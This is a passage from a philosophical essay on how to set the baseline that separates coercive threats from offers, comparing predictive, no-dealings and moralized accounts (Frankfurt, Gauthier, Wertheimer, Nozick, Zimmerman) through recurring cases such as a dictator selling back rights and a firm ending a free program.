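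Frankfurt instead asks what would happen if P did not intervene. The shopkeeper intervenes by handing over bread. Without that, the customer would have none, so the shopkeeper is making an offer whatever price he charges. By the same reasoning, the regular supplier is also making an offer. Stevens accepts that this seems right, because P has cancelled his earlier terms and replaced them with worse ones.

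The non-intervention baseline gives stranger results when P proposes to withhold something. In one of Stevens's examples, a parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she goes on misbehaving. If the parent does not intervene, the child gets no money, so misbehaving leaves her no worse off than the baseline and the parent has made an offer. In another, a magistrate tells an offender that he will not be fined if he pleads guilty. Without intervention there is no fine, so the magistrate has made a threat. Stevens thinks the parent has made a threat and the magistrate an offer.

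To deal with such cases, Frankfurt holds that a proposal to withhold a benefit is a threat if it meets three conditions:

1. Dependence: Q cannot readily get the benefit from anyone else.
2. Need: without the benefit, Q's welfare would deteriorate significantly, or a condition she finds undesirable would continue.
3. Unfair price: P demands something unfair or improper in return.

Someone who meets all three conditions has Q in his power. To show why dependence matters, Frankfurt imagined a man with magic seven-league boots who meets a robber. The man can leave instantly and without effort, so the robber's demand for his money or his life is at most an ineffective threat.

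With these conditions added, the regular supplier is making a threat after all, as long as the addict needs the drug and has no other source. The same is true of the innocent stranger, because the conditions do not depend on who used to supply the addict or why the supply stopped. Frankfurt therefore loses the distinction Nozick drew between them, but he can classify the dictator and the penicillin buyer as making threats without examining their earlier conduct. The case of the free supplier is less clear, since a shopkeeper could probably survive without accounting software.

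Stevens accepts the dependence condition and rejects the other two. Frankfurt had argued for the need condition with the example of someone who improperly offers Q a million dollars that she could get nowhere else. He saw no threat in this, because she could live well enough without the money. Stevens supposes instead that P already owes Q the million and will pay only if she does something for him. Stevens thinks this is clearly a threat even if Q is rich, since "a weak threat is a threat".

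The debt makes this reply less neutral than it looks. If P was never going to pay, he has made Q an offer by Stevens's own criteria, like the hopeless debtor in Lyons's example. Anyone who still calls it a threat is relying on the fact that P owes Q the money.

Stevens objects to Frankfurt's unfair-price condition with the case of an employee who embezzles from her firm and would struggle to find another job. Her employer says he will dismiss her unless she stops. This is clearly a threat, even though the price is fair. The condition also introduces a moral judgment into what began as a neutral account. Frankfurt recognises that fairness can make the same proposal both a threat and an offer. If a judge tells a convicted thief to pay a $50 fine or go to prison for ten years, Frankfurt counts this as a threat of prison and an offer of freedom at a bargain price.

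Stevens traces these difficulties to the word "intervene". Nobody can intervene by doing nothing, he says, but people can be responsible for what they fail to do, as he might be for the death of a pot plant he didn't water. So he describes proposals by the states of affairs P will be responsible for. But a passer-by who also didn't water the plant isn't responsible for its death. The owner is, because looking after it was up to him, which is close to saying he ought to have watered it.

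For Frankfurt, coercion requires a motive that Q cannot resist and does not want to be moved by, so identifying a threat does not settle whether Q was coerced. According to the handout, he thinks that someone who hands over a wallet because it is the most reasonable thing to do has acted under duress but has not been coerced, and remains morally responsible. An offer can also coerce, as when a man hates his craving for fame but cannot refuse someone who offers to make him famous. On this view, P cannot avoid coercing Q just by turning his threat into an offer, but far fewer robbery victims count as coerced.

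### How far back to look

The handout describes Frankfurt's baseline as what would have happened "had the proposer never intervened at all", whereas Stevens excludes only the intervention that P's proposal mentions. On Stevens's baseline, which excludes only the return of a right, the dictator's proposal is still an offer. It becomes a threat if we exclude everything he has done to Q, because she would then still have all ten rights.

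A neutral baseline therefore needs a date, which could be just before the proposal or just before P began the plan that led to it. Alternatively, one could compare Q's position with what it would have been if she had never dealt with P.

| Case | Just before the proposal | Before P began the plan | World without P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Offer | Threat | Threat, unless someone worse would have ruled |
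| Second highwayman | Offer if the baseline is what Q expects | Threat | Threat |
| Penicillin buyer | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Free supplier | Offer | Depends on when the plan began | Threat, unless Q's earlier gains outweigh her loss |
| Ruler | Threat if the wells are still open | Threat | Threat, unless the wells would not exist without him |

The ruler is the exception in the first column because households can still draw water when he announces his terms. He could close the wells for a week first, but then he would be doing what the dictator does.

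The second highwayman tells the traveller he will kill her, and only then demands money. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends on whether the baseline follows Q's beliefs or the facts. Stevens uses what Q expects, even when P intends his proposal as a threat. If the facts set the baseline, the highwayman has threatened her if he was only pretending that he would kill her, but has made her an offer if he really was about to shoot and then thought of asking for money. That would be strange, because a robber could then defend himself by proving that he had been ready to commit murder.

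Moving the date back to the start of the plan avoids both results. It also catches the dictator and the penicillin buyer, provided that each acted in order to make his later demand. The difficulty is finding out when a plan began and what P was trying to achieve. The free supplier might have formed its plan at any of three times:

| When P decided to make the demand | Q's monthly baseline | If Q refuses | Result |
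|---|---|---|---|
| Before releasing the free program | 20, with the old suppliers | 0 | Threat |
| After the rivals closed, with the program still running | 30, with the free program | 0 | Threat |
| After ending the program to save money | 0 | 0 | Offer |

Q sees the same events and receives the same message in each version. The firm that planned this from the outset also seems to harm her less than the firm that thought of it later, because the first firm's plan began before she had the free program. In a real company, there may be no single moment when it formed the plan. A manager might have hoped for this outcome in the first year, while the board might not have approved the new terms until the third. Zimmerman also treats P's intention as relevant, which raises a similar problem of proof.

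Even perfect knowledge of P's intentions would not always help. Suppose the dictator took away civil rights because he feared a revolt, and realised only a year later that he could sell them back. His plan began after the loss, so the baseline is 40 rather than 100, and his proposals are offers. It is hard to see why his subjects should care what he was thinking when he took their rights.

One could ignore motives and set the baseline just before P first did anything that left Q worse off. This gives the right answer about the frightened dictator. But if the village shopkeeper's success drove the only other baker out of business twenty years ago, each increase in his bread price would now count as a threat to his customers. Judging the size of their loss would also require working out how the other bakery would have fared since then. And if the harm P did to Q in those years counts, it seems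 arbitrary to leave out the benefits.

### A world without P

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, developed a no-dealings baseline as part of an argument that self-interested people have reason to accept the moral constraints they would agree to in a rational bargain. The result of a bargain depends on what each party starts with. The economist James Buchanan had proposed starting from whatever people would hold after taking what they could from one another and defending the rest. Gauthier's objection, as Torek (1994) reports it in *Liberties, Not Rights*, was in effect a worry about baseline manipulation. He objected that anyone who kept such a bargain would invite others to use predation and coercion as a prelude to bargaining.

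Gauthier called his solution the proviso, after John Locke's condition that people who take land from the commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso, as quoted in Lehning's *Right constraints?* (1990), forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". To judge whether one person, P, has worsened the situation of another, Q, Gauthier compares Q's situation with what she could have expected in P's absence. He judges P's gains by what P could have expected in Q's absence.

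Someone violates Gauthier's proviso only if he gains from other people's presence and leaves them worse off than they would be without him. Gauthier's example is a fisherman who dumps waste in a river and kills fish downstream. He harms the people there, but he doesn't violate the proviso, because he would have dumped the waste even if they didn't exist and so gains nothing from their presence. If he then charges them to stop, he does gain from their presence and violates the proviso, even if he had not planned to charge them when he began dumping. If the baseline were instead set at the time he formed that plan, it would already include the dead fish, and his proposal would count as an offer.

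Setting the baseline without considering motives has a drawback, because P gets credit for every benefit he has ever given Q. Suppose Q would have 50 without P and has 100 with a free service from him. P now says he will end the service unless she does something that leaves her 49 worse off. If she refuses, she goes back to the 50 she would have had without him.

| Baseline | Q's baseline | If Q complies | If Q refuses | Result |
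|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the proposal | 100 | 51 | 50 | Threat |
| World without P | 50 | 51 | 50 | Offer |

With a no-dealings baseline, P can demand anything that leaves Q worse off by less than 50 and still count as making an offer. If his service had raised her to 200, he could demand almost 150. The result may seem reasonable if he only wants a fee, since few people think a firm must provide a free service for ever. But the baseline limits only the size of the demand, so he could equally demand her vote, or her silence about something she has seen.

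If Q's old alternative has disappeared and refusing would leave her at 0, she falls below 50 and P's proposal is a threat. P therefore has a reason to keep one rival in business. The free supplier kept no rival in business, and refusing leaves Q 20 a month worse off than if P had never existed. But Q had already gained 360 from three years of free software, and if those gains count, she stays ahead for the first eighteen months after the shutdown. If a new rival opened within that time, refusing P's terms would never leave her worse off overall.

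Gauthier accepts a similar limit in his account of property. At one stage of his argument, he allows someone to take the crop Q has grown if the taker compensates her for her effort and the use she intended to make of it. She must suffer no net loss, but she has no right to the market price. Gauthier then argues for exclusive property rights, which would let her insist on that price, but Torek thinks this argument fails.

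It is also unclear what P's absence means. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, ask how long it should last. If P had never existed, his children would not exist either, so a father who abuses his daughter does not count as worsening her situation unless her life is worse than no life at all. If P is absent only for the moment, the proviso forbids too much. Two people who have often helped each other may compete for the same object, and the loser would have been better off if the winner had been away that day. A momentary absence would also leave the dictator's earlier acts in place, so his subjects would still be without their rights.

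What other people would have done complicates the comparison further. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave-owner whose slaves would otherwise have belonged to an even crueller man. The slaves are better off than they would have been without their actual owner, so he has not worsened their situation in Gauthier's sense. A dictator could make the same defence if a more brutal general was waiting to take power.

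To apply this baseline to the ruler who charges for water, one would have to imagine the country without its government. If the state dug the wells, households might have had no water without it, and a day's work a week for water could look like a good deal. Lehning notes that the American political philosopher John Rawls rejected this kind of comparison. Rawls did not want to estimate how much better off people were than if they had never belonged to society.

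Choosing the right date doesn't help either if P can change what Q wants. In another of Hubin and Lambeth's cases, a father uses psychological and neurological techniques to raise his children to desire only to serve him. Gauthier measures well-being by the satisfaction of preferences, and the children's preferences are more fully satisfied with their father than without him. By that measure he has not made them worse off, though Hubin and Lambeth think he has clearly taken advantage of them.

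Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with an arrangement that leaves one worse off, but disagrees about the baseline. Gauthier compares the arrangement with the situation in which the parties never met. Viminitz prefers to compare it with the one in which they have met and fail to agree, and says the difference is often a matter of life and death. For example, if a traveller had never met a highwayman, she would be alive and still have her purse, but if they meet and fail to agree, he kills her.

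That may be the right comparison for deciding whether she should pay, but it cannot distinguish threats from offers. Refusing P's proposal is the same as failing to reach an agreement, so refusing would always leave Q at the baseline, and no proposal would count as a threat.

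## Baselines set by what P owes Q

If P steals Q's bicycle, she still has a right to it. So if the baseline is what P owes Q, he cannot lower it just by taking things from her. Philosophers call accounts of coercion that use such a baseline moralized, because applying them requires first deciding what people owe one another. Wertheimer's account is the best known of these.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

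On Wertheimer's account, P's proposal coerces Q only if it meets two conditions:

1. Rights: if Q refuses, P will leave her worse off than she has a right to be with respect to P.
2. Choice: Q has no reasonable choice but to comply.

In *Just Bargains*, Jeffrey Gauthier (not the Gauthier who devised the proviso) explains the rights condition with one of Wertheimer's examples. A lifeguard sees a swimmer in distress and says he will rescue her only if she pays him a large sum. Paying is better for her than drowning, but if she refuses, he will give her less than she has a right to expect from a lifeguard, so his proposal is a threat. The same proposal from a passer-by with no duty to rescue anyone could be an offer. The swimmer has no reasonable choice but to pay in either case, so only the rights condition separates the two.

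Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, notes that if a passer-by owes strangers a free rescue, his demand for payment is presumably a threat even if he ordinarily lets people drown. He can change what people expect of him by neglecting his duty for years, but he still has the duty.

The rights condition also exempts some proposals that make Q's position worse from counting as coercion. A prosecutor tells a defendant that he will drop a serious charge if she pleads guilty to a lesser one. She was better off before he began prosecuting her, but if he is entitled to bring the serious charge, refusing leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be. Wertheimer concludes that the prosecutor is not coercing her.

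Garnett (2018) adapts another pair of Wertheimer's cases in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*. A private pharmacist sells a customer urgently needed medicine for $50, a reasonable price that he can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Both pharmacists withhold the medicine until the customer pays, and both customers have little choice. Yet only the second customer could justifiably demand his money back on the grounds that he was coerced. The obvious explanation is that only he had a right to the medicine without paying.

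As Garnett formulates the view, the right must hold all things considered. Suppose P owns a walled garden and will stop Q from climbing into it unless she signs a contract. Restricting where someone can go normally needs justifying, but P's ownership of the garden justifies it. He hasn't coerced her into signing, and she can't get out of the contract by citing the wall.

The choice condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial, and it also requires a moral judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the threat of a beating might support Q's claim that she had no choice but to sign a contract, yet might not support the same claim about committing a murder. A lack of choice is also not enough by itself for coercion. Wertheimer gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die unless she consents to losing her leg. She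 may feel that she has no choice, but nobody thinks that her consent is invalid or that the surgeon assaults her by operating.

### Two related accounts

Lyons's formula, published twelve years before Wertheimer's book, combines a moral baseline (the terms Q has a right to) with a predictive baseline (the terms P would otherwise have given her). A proposal can be coercive if it falls short of either.

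The predictive part covers cases where P owes Q nothing. In one of Lyons's examples, a donor has given money to a college for years and now says he will stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and his demand may well be just. Under Wertheimer's rights condition, the donor's proposal is an offer. Zimmerman agrees with Lyons that it is a coercive threat, and uses the case to argue against Frankfurt's requirement that P demand something improper.

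Lyons's formula also depends on what Q knows. If she wrongly believes that she has no right to easier terms, and P would not ordinarily offer them, Lyons says that P's offer may wrong her without coercing her. Under this formula, a dictator could convince a generation of subjects that their rights had always been privileges, then sell the rights back without coercing anyone. Wertheimer's rights condition avoids this result because it depends on the rights Q has, whether or not she knows about them.

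Lyons noticed another gap in his formula. It requires P to propose the exchange, so it misses the case where P makes Q need something and then waits for her to beg for it on any terms. Lyons thought this would be worse than ordinary coercion and called it "hyper-coercive".

Haksar and Berman test a threat by asking whether it would be wrong for P to carry it out. An employer may threaten to dismiss a worker unless she arrives on time, because he may dismiss people who are always late, but he may not threaten to burn down her house. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, finds a similar idea in many moralized accounts, including Wertheimer's.

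Setting the baseline by what P owes Q makes some difficult cases easier. Some predictive baselines depend on whether the second highwayman already intended to shoot the traveller when he asked for her money. His intention makes no difference here, because he is not permitted to shoot her in either case.

Anderson doubts that the wrongness of the threatened act explains why threats are wrong. Picking someone's pocket is wrong, but a thief who announces that he is about to do it mostly helps his victim guard her wallet. Anderson also compares a man who falsely tells Q that somebody else is going to attack her with one who falsely tells her that he will attack her himself. Both lies may frighten her equally, and neither man intends to attack her. The second lie is still a much more serious wrong and may amount to assault. Anderson attributes the difference to the power that makes a threat credible.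 If he is right, Berman's rule could still identify most wrongful threats correctly without explaining why they are wrong.

Stevens gives a counterexample to the way the moral baseline separates threats from offers. A blackmailer demands money from Q and says that otherwise he will tell the police that she tried to pervert the course of justice. Stevens supposes that the blackmailer has a duty to tell them. If Q refuses, he will do exactly what he ought to do, so on the moral baseline refusing leaves her no worse off and he has made her an offer. But people call this a threat as readily as when a blackmailer says he will tell the newspapers about an affair. A defender of the moral baseline could say that this blackmailer wrongs the public by offering to suppress evidence, and does not wrong Q. That would explain why he deserves punishment, but it would still be odd to tell Q that nobody had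 threatened her.

### The five cases

| Case | What P owes Q when he makes his proposal | Result on the moral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | All her rights, without conditions | Threat |
| Second highwayman | To leave her both her purse and her life | Threat |
| Penicillin buyer | Disputed | Threat only if he must sell at a fair price |
| Free supplier | Nothing, unless it promised to continue | Offer |
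| Ruler | Water, if her claim to it does not depend on his decree | Threat if he owes it, otherwise an offer |

In the dictator's case, Q falls from 100 to 40 when he takes ten rights worth 6 each. He still owes her all ten, so the baseline stays at 100 and refusing his first deal leaves her 60 below it. If he takes fifteen rights, refusing leaves her at 10, which is 90 below the baseline. The more he takes, the further below the baseline she is if she refuses, whereas the harsher dictator looked more generous on a test that considers only the deals.

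The later deals are threats too. After nine deals, Q is at 58 and still lacks one right. If the dictator gave her that right for nothing, as he should, she would be at 64, so refusing the tenth deal leaves her at least 6 below the level he owes her. If he also owes her compensation for the nine tasks she has already done, at 4 each, the baseline is still 100.

The penicillin buyer is harder to classify. If buying up a whole market is permissible and nobody has a duty to sell cheaply to the sick, his proposal to Q is an offer. Perhaps he does have a duty to sell her a dose at a fair price, since she needs it badly and he would lose little by it. But then anyone who owned the last of the penicillin would have the same duty, and the proposal would be a threat regardless of how he came to control the supply. His earlier conduct affects the classification only if he wronged Q by buying the stock,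 before he had ever heard of her.

On the moral baseline, the free supplier's proposal is an offer. A firm may normally stop giving away a program, and after it has done so, a shopkeeper who refuses its new terms still has everything it owes her. Announcing the card-payment condition while the free program was still running, instead of waiting a month, would also have been an offer. A careful firm will not promise to keep the program free, because the promise would give the shopkeeper a right to it and so change the result.

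Two people can also get around the moral baseline by dividing the work, because the baseline counts only the rights Q has with respect to P. Suppose a dictator forbids his subjects to leave the country, and his brother, a private citizen, smuggles people out in return for some unpleasant task. The brother owes nobody a passage, so by this baseline he is making an offer. If the two planned this together, one could treat them as a single party. If the brother merely saw an opportunity, he resembles the innocent stranger who offers drugs to the addict, and many people would say he is exploiting the subjects without coercing them.

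### Who decides what is owed

After the ruler cancels his people's claim to the wells, they still have everything the law says is theirs. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that property law always works something like this. Hale, a law professor at Columbia, was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to protect property and otherwise stop people from compelling one another. Carver thought protecting property meant preventing force against owners. Hale replied that the law also forbids people to touch an owner's things peacefully, and that the government will use force to stop them.

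He then considered a worker who owns nothing. The worker must eat, and no law forbids eating in general, but all the food in the community belongs to someone, and he may not touch it without the owner's permission. He also needs permission to grow his own food or make goods to sell, because the land and machinery have owners too. The owners will lift these prohibitions for money, and to get money he has to work for one of them. "It is the law that coerces him into wage-work", Hale concluded. On a smaller scale, someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying its owner to release her from a legal duty to leave it alone.

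Hale did not mean this as a condemnation. He thought that workers also coerce employers by withholding their labour, that customers do the same with their cash, and that nearly all incomes come from pressure of this kind. But his argument is a problem for anyone who equates what P owes Q with what the law requires of P. On that view, an employer's proposal is an offer because the law gives him the factory and gives the worker no claim on it. If the law gave her a share in the factory, he would be threatening her by making her work for access to it. Anyone who writes the law, or has enough influence over those who do, can therefore turn threats into offers.

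A defender of the moral baseline can answer that it depends on moral rights, which no decree can cancel. This answer is convincing for the wells, because water is necessary for life and most people would say the households still have a claim to it. It is less convincing where the law created the thing in question. Few people have firm views about what a software firm would owe its users without contract or copyright law.

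Giving up rights altogether also looks unattractive. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an online essay on Hale's argument, points out that the argument applies to bodies as much as to factories. The law also forbids people to take one another's kidneys, so on Hale's reasoning someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. Hale could accept this, since he uses the word "coercion" without any moral judgment, but then we can call something coercion and still know very little about whether to object to it.

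Disputes about moral rights can be just as hard to settle. Wertheimer imagines a mother whose child will die without expensive surgery that the state will not pay for. A millionaire says he will pay if she becomes his mistress. In Wertheimer's view, the millionaire is exploiting her but violating none of her rights, because he has no obligation to spend his money on her. Wertheimer therefore thinks her consent may still be valid. Jeffrey Gauthier objects that Wertheimer simply assumes there is no moral right to health care, a right that would have made the bargain unnecessary. But such a right would most naturally be a right against the state. In that case, the state has wronged her, and the millionaire's proposal is still an offer.

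Wertheimer sometimes decides what rights people have by considering the effects of allowing a kind of proposal. An employer who will hire a woman only if she has sex with him leaves her worse off than she has a right to be, because if employers could not make such demands, they would still need workers and would offer better terms. But he thinks forbidding the millionaire's proposal would only take away the mother's chance of paying for the surgery. Jeffrey Gauthier replies that permitting such bargains can, over time, worsen the conditions that lead people to accept them. He cites Norman Daniels, who argued that an established market in hazardous work tends to increase the inequalities that made the work attractive.

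This way of deciding rights could give Q a claim against people who create the needs they offer to meet. If the dictator could get nothing for the rights he took, he would have less reason to take them. Refusing to recognise his bargains might deny his present subjects a chance to recover their rights, but it would protect others from losing theirs. The argument is weaker against the free supplier, because a rule that stopped firms from imposing costly terms on people who had come to depend on a free service would also discourage firms from providing free services, such as the one from which Q gained 360 before it closed.

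### Nozick's preference rule

Nozick's rule combines the two baselines by using whichever Q prefers. Let *E* be her position in the expected course of events and *M* her position if P does what he owes her. If higher numbers mean outcomes she likes better, then:

baseline = the larger of *E* and *M*

P's proposal is a threat if refusing leaves Q below that level. To turn a threat into an offer, P must therefore lower both *E* and *M*, which is harder than lowering one.

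| Situation | *E* | *M* | If Q refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator has taken ten rights | 40 | 100 | 40 | Threat |
| The free program is still running | 30 | 0 | 0 | Threat |
| The free program closed a month ago | 0 | 0 | 0 | Offer |
| It closed a month ago, although P had promised to keep it free | 0 | 30 | 0 | Threat |

In the dictator's case, *E* has fallen but *M* has not, so the moral baseline applies. Even if he took one right a year and waited until nobody expected to get any of them back, his proposals would still be threats. While the free program is running, P owes Q nothing, but Q expects to have it next month, so the predictive baseline applies. The rule therefore covers both wrongful taking and the sudden withdrawal of a benefit Q is used to.

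It does not cover a benefit that P withdraws slowly and permissibly. Suppose the firm announces in January that the free program will close at the end of the year, or removes features until a program that was worth 30 a month to Q is worth nothing. The firm attaches no condition, so it is not making a proposal, and it is not breaking a promise. By the following January both *E* and *M* are 0, and the firm can make its demand about card payments as an offer.

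One could defend this result on the ground that considerate people give notice before ending a favour, but notice protects Q only if she can use the time. Suppose a neighbour has driven Q to work for years. In March he tells her that he will stop in June, and in September he offers to start again if she pays for the petrol. Hardly anyone would call that a threat, but Q had three months to find another way of getting to work. A shopkeeper whose software suppliers have all closed can spend a year looking for a new one and find nothing. Notice lowers what Q expects in both cases, and the preference rule treats the neighbour and the firm alike because it takes account of her expectations and not her alternatives.

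The rule is also too strict about sudden changes. Like the usual baseline, it makes the village shopkeeper's overnight price rise a threat. If he had announced the rise with a sign a few weeks earlier, it would have been an offer. The rule therefore treats an ordinary shopkeeper who forgets the sign more harshly than a firm that plans its squeeze a year ahead.

P can also manipulate this baseline by changing what Q prefers. The father in Hubin and Lambeth's example raised his children to want only to serve him. If they prefer a life of service to the freedom he owes them, the rule selects the life of service as the baseline. If he then tells a daughter that she may go on serving him only if she gives him her savings, he still threatens her, because she loses by refusing. But if he instead offers her independence in exchange for her savings, she can refuse and keep the life she prefers. The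 rule would not count this as a threat, even though he is charging her for something he owes her.

Gorr thought that Nozick had given Q's preferences too small a role, and he would let them control the baseline in every case. He saw no reason for them to matter less when the two baselines agree than when they diverge. His view makes it very hard for P to lower the baseline by changing Q's circumstances or her legal rights. The dictator's subjects would still rather have their liberties, the shopkeeper would still rather have free software, and the households would still rather have free water, so on his view all the proposals are threats.

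By the same standard, most ordinary business consists of threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a worker who would like to be paid for doing nothing and a customer who would like free electricity. An employer who dismisses people for shirking and a utility that cuts off people who do not pay both leave them worse off than they would like to be. The travel agent also threatens his customer by this standard, since she would prefer a free holiday. One could exclude unreasonable preferences, but the encyclopedia says there is no easy way to identify them. Excluding preferences for things that nobody owes Q or usually gives her would turn Gorr's baseline back into Nozick's.

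### Circularity and explanation

Hale thought that defining coercion by what people owe one another made arguments about it circular. He imagined a driver who promises to take enough care not to run over a pedestrian if the pedestrian pays him a thousand dollars. Most people would call this a threat, Hale believed, because the driver has a duty to take care anyway. But if coercion means making someone pay to prevent a breach of legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, however much private pressure it permits. If it means making someone pay to prevent a breach of moral duty, people will reason in a circle. They will condemn a form of economic pressure they dislike because it is coercive, forgetting that they could call it coercive only because they had already judged it unjustified.

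People can avoid the circle if they settle the right first and use it to reach a different conclusion. In the case of the corrupt pharmacist, they start from his duty to dispense the medicine for free and conclude that the customer may recover his $50. Someone can accept the first claim and still dispute the second. *Coercion and coercive offers (2026)*, a university handout on Wertheimer, explains that he did not expect every claim about coercion to depend on the same facts. What makes a confession invalid may not be enough to relieve someone of responsibility for a crime, so after deciding that P violated Q's rights, we still have to decide what follows from the violation.

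Anyone who accepts this reply cannot use the idea of coercion to decide whether the penicillin buyer was allowed to corner the market, or whether the free supplier was allowed to close its program, because they must answer those questions before they can say whether there was coercion. Moralized accounts are most useful where people already agree about rights, which they do not in the most puzzling cases of baseline manipulation.

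Zimmerman makes a related complaint about the long dispute over whether employers coerce workers in a capitalist economy. Both sides have treated coercion as a reason to object to low-wage bargains. If workers are coerced only when employers violate their rights, the two sides must settle whether the system is just before they can say whether it is coercive, and by then, he remarks, nobody would care about the answer. *Taking liberties* (Zimmerman 2002) later criticised this general practice as "essential moralization", which makes freedom derivative of other moral claims.

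Zimmerman also thinks that moralized accounts explain the wrong thing. In his view, coercion is objectionable because it undermines freedom, whereas these accounts appeal to an earlier obligation, such as the slave-owner's duty not to beat anyone. That duty explains why the beating is wrong, but Zimmerman wants to know what is wrong with using the beating to control the slave. An account with two baselines also needs two explanations, since there may be no earlier wrong in cases that rely on the predictive baseline.

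Two cases that an editor put to Zimmerman suggest that rights still matter. In the first, Q saves and borrows to buy a car that she needs to earn a living. Years later P steals it and offers to return it if she does a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, Q stole the car from P, who owns many. Years later he finds it, takes it back and makes her the same offer. Q loses the same thing and faces the same choice in both cases, but P was entitled to take the car only in the second. Zimmerman is sure that P's offer is coercive in the first case but unsure about the second. He says that a few intuitions may have to give way if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong. Someone who feels certain that P is merely driving a hard bargain in the second case has a reason to keep the moral baseline.

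Lawful penalties raise the opposite difficulty. If a government sets a fair fine for drunk driving, a driver who stays sober to avoid it has no right to escape the fine, so on Wertheimer's rights condition nobody has coerced him. Garnett adds the case of a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, to a buyer who did not make him poor. He also describes a woman who tells her partner, who cannot imagine life without her, that she will leave him unless he breaks with his religious community. On plausible assumptions, none of these proposals violates anyone's rights, but many people think at least one is coercive.

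Wertheimer answers that hard choices "which do not arise from injustice are not coercive in any important moral sense". Berman similarly holds that claims about coercion matter only when they show that someone acted wrongly, or that a person is not to blame or not bound by an agreement. Garnett agrees that a moralized account is right for those purposes, but he thinks people also use "coercion" for something bad in a human life, which is being subject to another person's will. He compares this with autonomy. Making a child eat her broccoli takes away some of the good of deciding for herself, although it may violate no right, whereas forcing a competent adult to eat hers violates a right as well. On Garnett's view, having to run her shop on the free supplier's terms could be bad for Q even if the supplier has respected all her rights.

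## Offers from someone who blocks the better alternatives

A slave whose owner offers to skip a beating in return for a task is glad of the offer, but he would much rather not be a slave. Zimmerman bases his account of coercion on that second preference. He accepts that the proposal is a genuine offer, but holds that it may still be coercive if the proposer is keeping the recipient out of a better situation than the one in which she receives it. We can apply this test without first settling what the proposer owes the recipient, and a proposer who has already lowered her position cannot defend himself by pointing out that she welcomes his proposal.

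### Three conditions

Zimmerman uses what normally happens to Q to tell offers from threats, but he also considers other situations she might have been in when the offer came. P's offer coerces her only if three conditions hold:

1. Preference: Q would strongly prefer some other pre-proposal situation to her actual one.
2. Feasibility: that other situation is historically, economically and technologically possible.
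3. Prevention: P actively prevents Q from being in it.

Almost everyone meets the preference condition. A commuter buying a train ticket would strongly prefer to step straight from her kitchen into her office, but nobody can travel like that, so the railway doesn't coerce her by selling her the ticket.

Feasibility is harder to judge when the better situation is possible but would cost P a great deal. Freeing a slave may cost the owner far more than he would ever agree to lose, yet Zimmerman thinks the slave's freedom is still feasible. Saying that the owner must free the slave whatever the cost would bring back the moral baseline. Instead, Zimmerman counts P's costs against feasibility only if P merely fails to give Q what she needs, not if P is actively keeping her from it. So the expense counts for a merchant who would have to bankrupt himself to buy the slave's freedom, but not for the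 owner.

P can prevent Q from being in a better situation without having removed her from it. A slave-owner who did not originally enslave a person still meets this prevention condition if he stops that person from freeing himself. A man who removed the life-jacket from Q's boat also meets it, even if he neither capsized the boat nor pushed her into the water. Under Zimmerman's test, P prevents Q from being in the better situation if she would have been in it without the obstacles he put in her way.

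An employer can also use this test in her own defence. Lyons described a working woman who is accused of coercing her cleaner into accepting low wages. She replies that the cleaner could not get as good a job elsewhere. Lyons took her to be denying that she had taken unfair advantage. Zimmerman thinks fairness is irrelevant, because the employer need only show that she isn't preventing the cleaner from earning more.

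### Kidnappers, monopolists and prosecutors

Zimmerman's main example, which he owes to the philosopher Stephen Stich, is set on an island with two factories. The owner of one kidnaps Q, brings her to the island and abandons her on the beach. The next day he tells her that he won't let her starve if she takes a job at his factory, where the jobs are much worse than those she could get on the mainland. In another version, the owner of the other factory, where the jobs are just as bad, sees her plight and makes her the same proposal before the kidnapper can.

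Both men make Q an offer, since she would rather have a bad job than starve, and both exploit her. Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces her. If the island wage is unfairly low, both men wrong her by offering it, but the kidnapper also wrongs her by making her dependent on whoever would employ her.

One might object that the distinction makes no difference to Q, who would be just as unable to reach the mainland if a storm had washed her ashore. Zimmerman agrees, but says he is trying to explain when P coerces Q, not merely when Q is unfree. He also argues that even if failing to help someone is as bad as harming her, the rival may be as much to blame as the kidnapper without having coerced anyone.

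The same reasoning distinguishes two sellers who charge the same outrageous price for penicillin. One bought up the market, and the other has the only penicillin left after an accident destroyed the rest. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the first seller coerces his customer and the second only exploits her. He can say this without deciding whether it is wrong to buy up a market.

Zimmerman wondered whether he needed a fourth condition because of two cases in which a prosecutor charges Q with trafficking in heroin and then offers to let her plead guilty to possession. In the first, the prosecutor believes that he has a strong case and realises only after bringing the charge that he could trade a lesser plea for evidence against her accomplices. In the second, the prosecutor believes that his case is weak on both charges but knows that Q doesn't know this. He brings the heavier charge to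 frighten her into pleading guilty to the lesser one.

Both prosecutors have removed Q from the situation she would prefer, in which she faces no charge. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the bluffing prosecutor coerces her. He therefore suggests that in some cases, and perhaps in all, P's offer coerces Q only if P blocked the better alternative in order to make her vulnerable to the offer. The confident prosecutor would also have brought the heavier charge anyway, while the bluffer would not, but Zimmerman points out that one cannot explain this difference without mentioning what each man intended.

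The example is weaker evidence for an intention condition than he suggests, because the bluffing prosecutor also relies on Q's mistaken belief about how strong the case is. A test of intention alone would need a prosecutor who has a strong case, hides nothing, and brings the heavier charge only to obtain a plea to the lesser one. It is much less clear that this prosecutor coerces Q.

An intention condition would not distinguish the two car cases, in which P offers Q a car on terms after either stealing her car or recovering his own car from her. In both cases, Q strongly prefers having the car and could have it if P were not stopping her. P's intention is also the same in both if he took the car in order to bargain with her. An owner who recovers his property for that purpose therefore meets all four conditions, so Zimmerman's conditions imply that he is coercing the thief, although Zimmerman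 was unsure what to say about him.

### Alexander's objection

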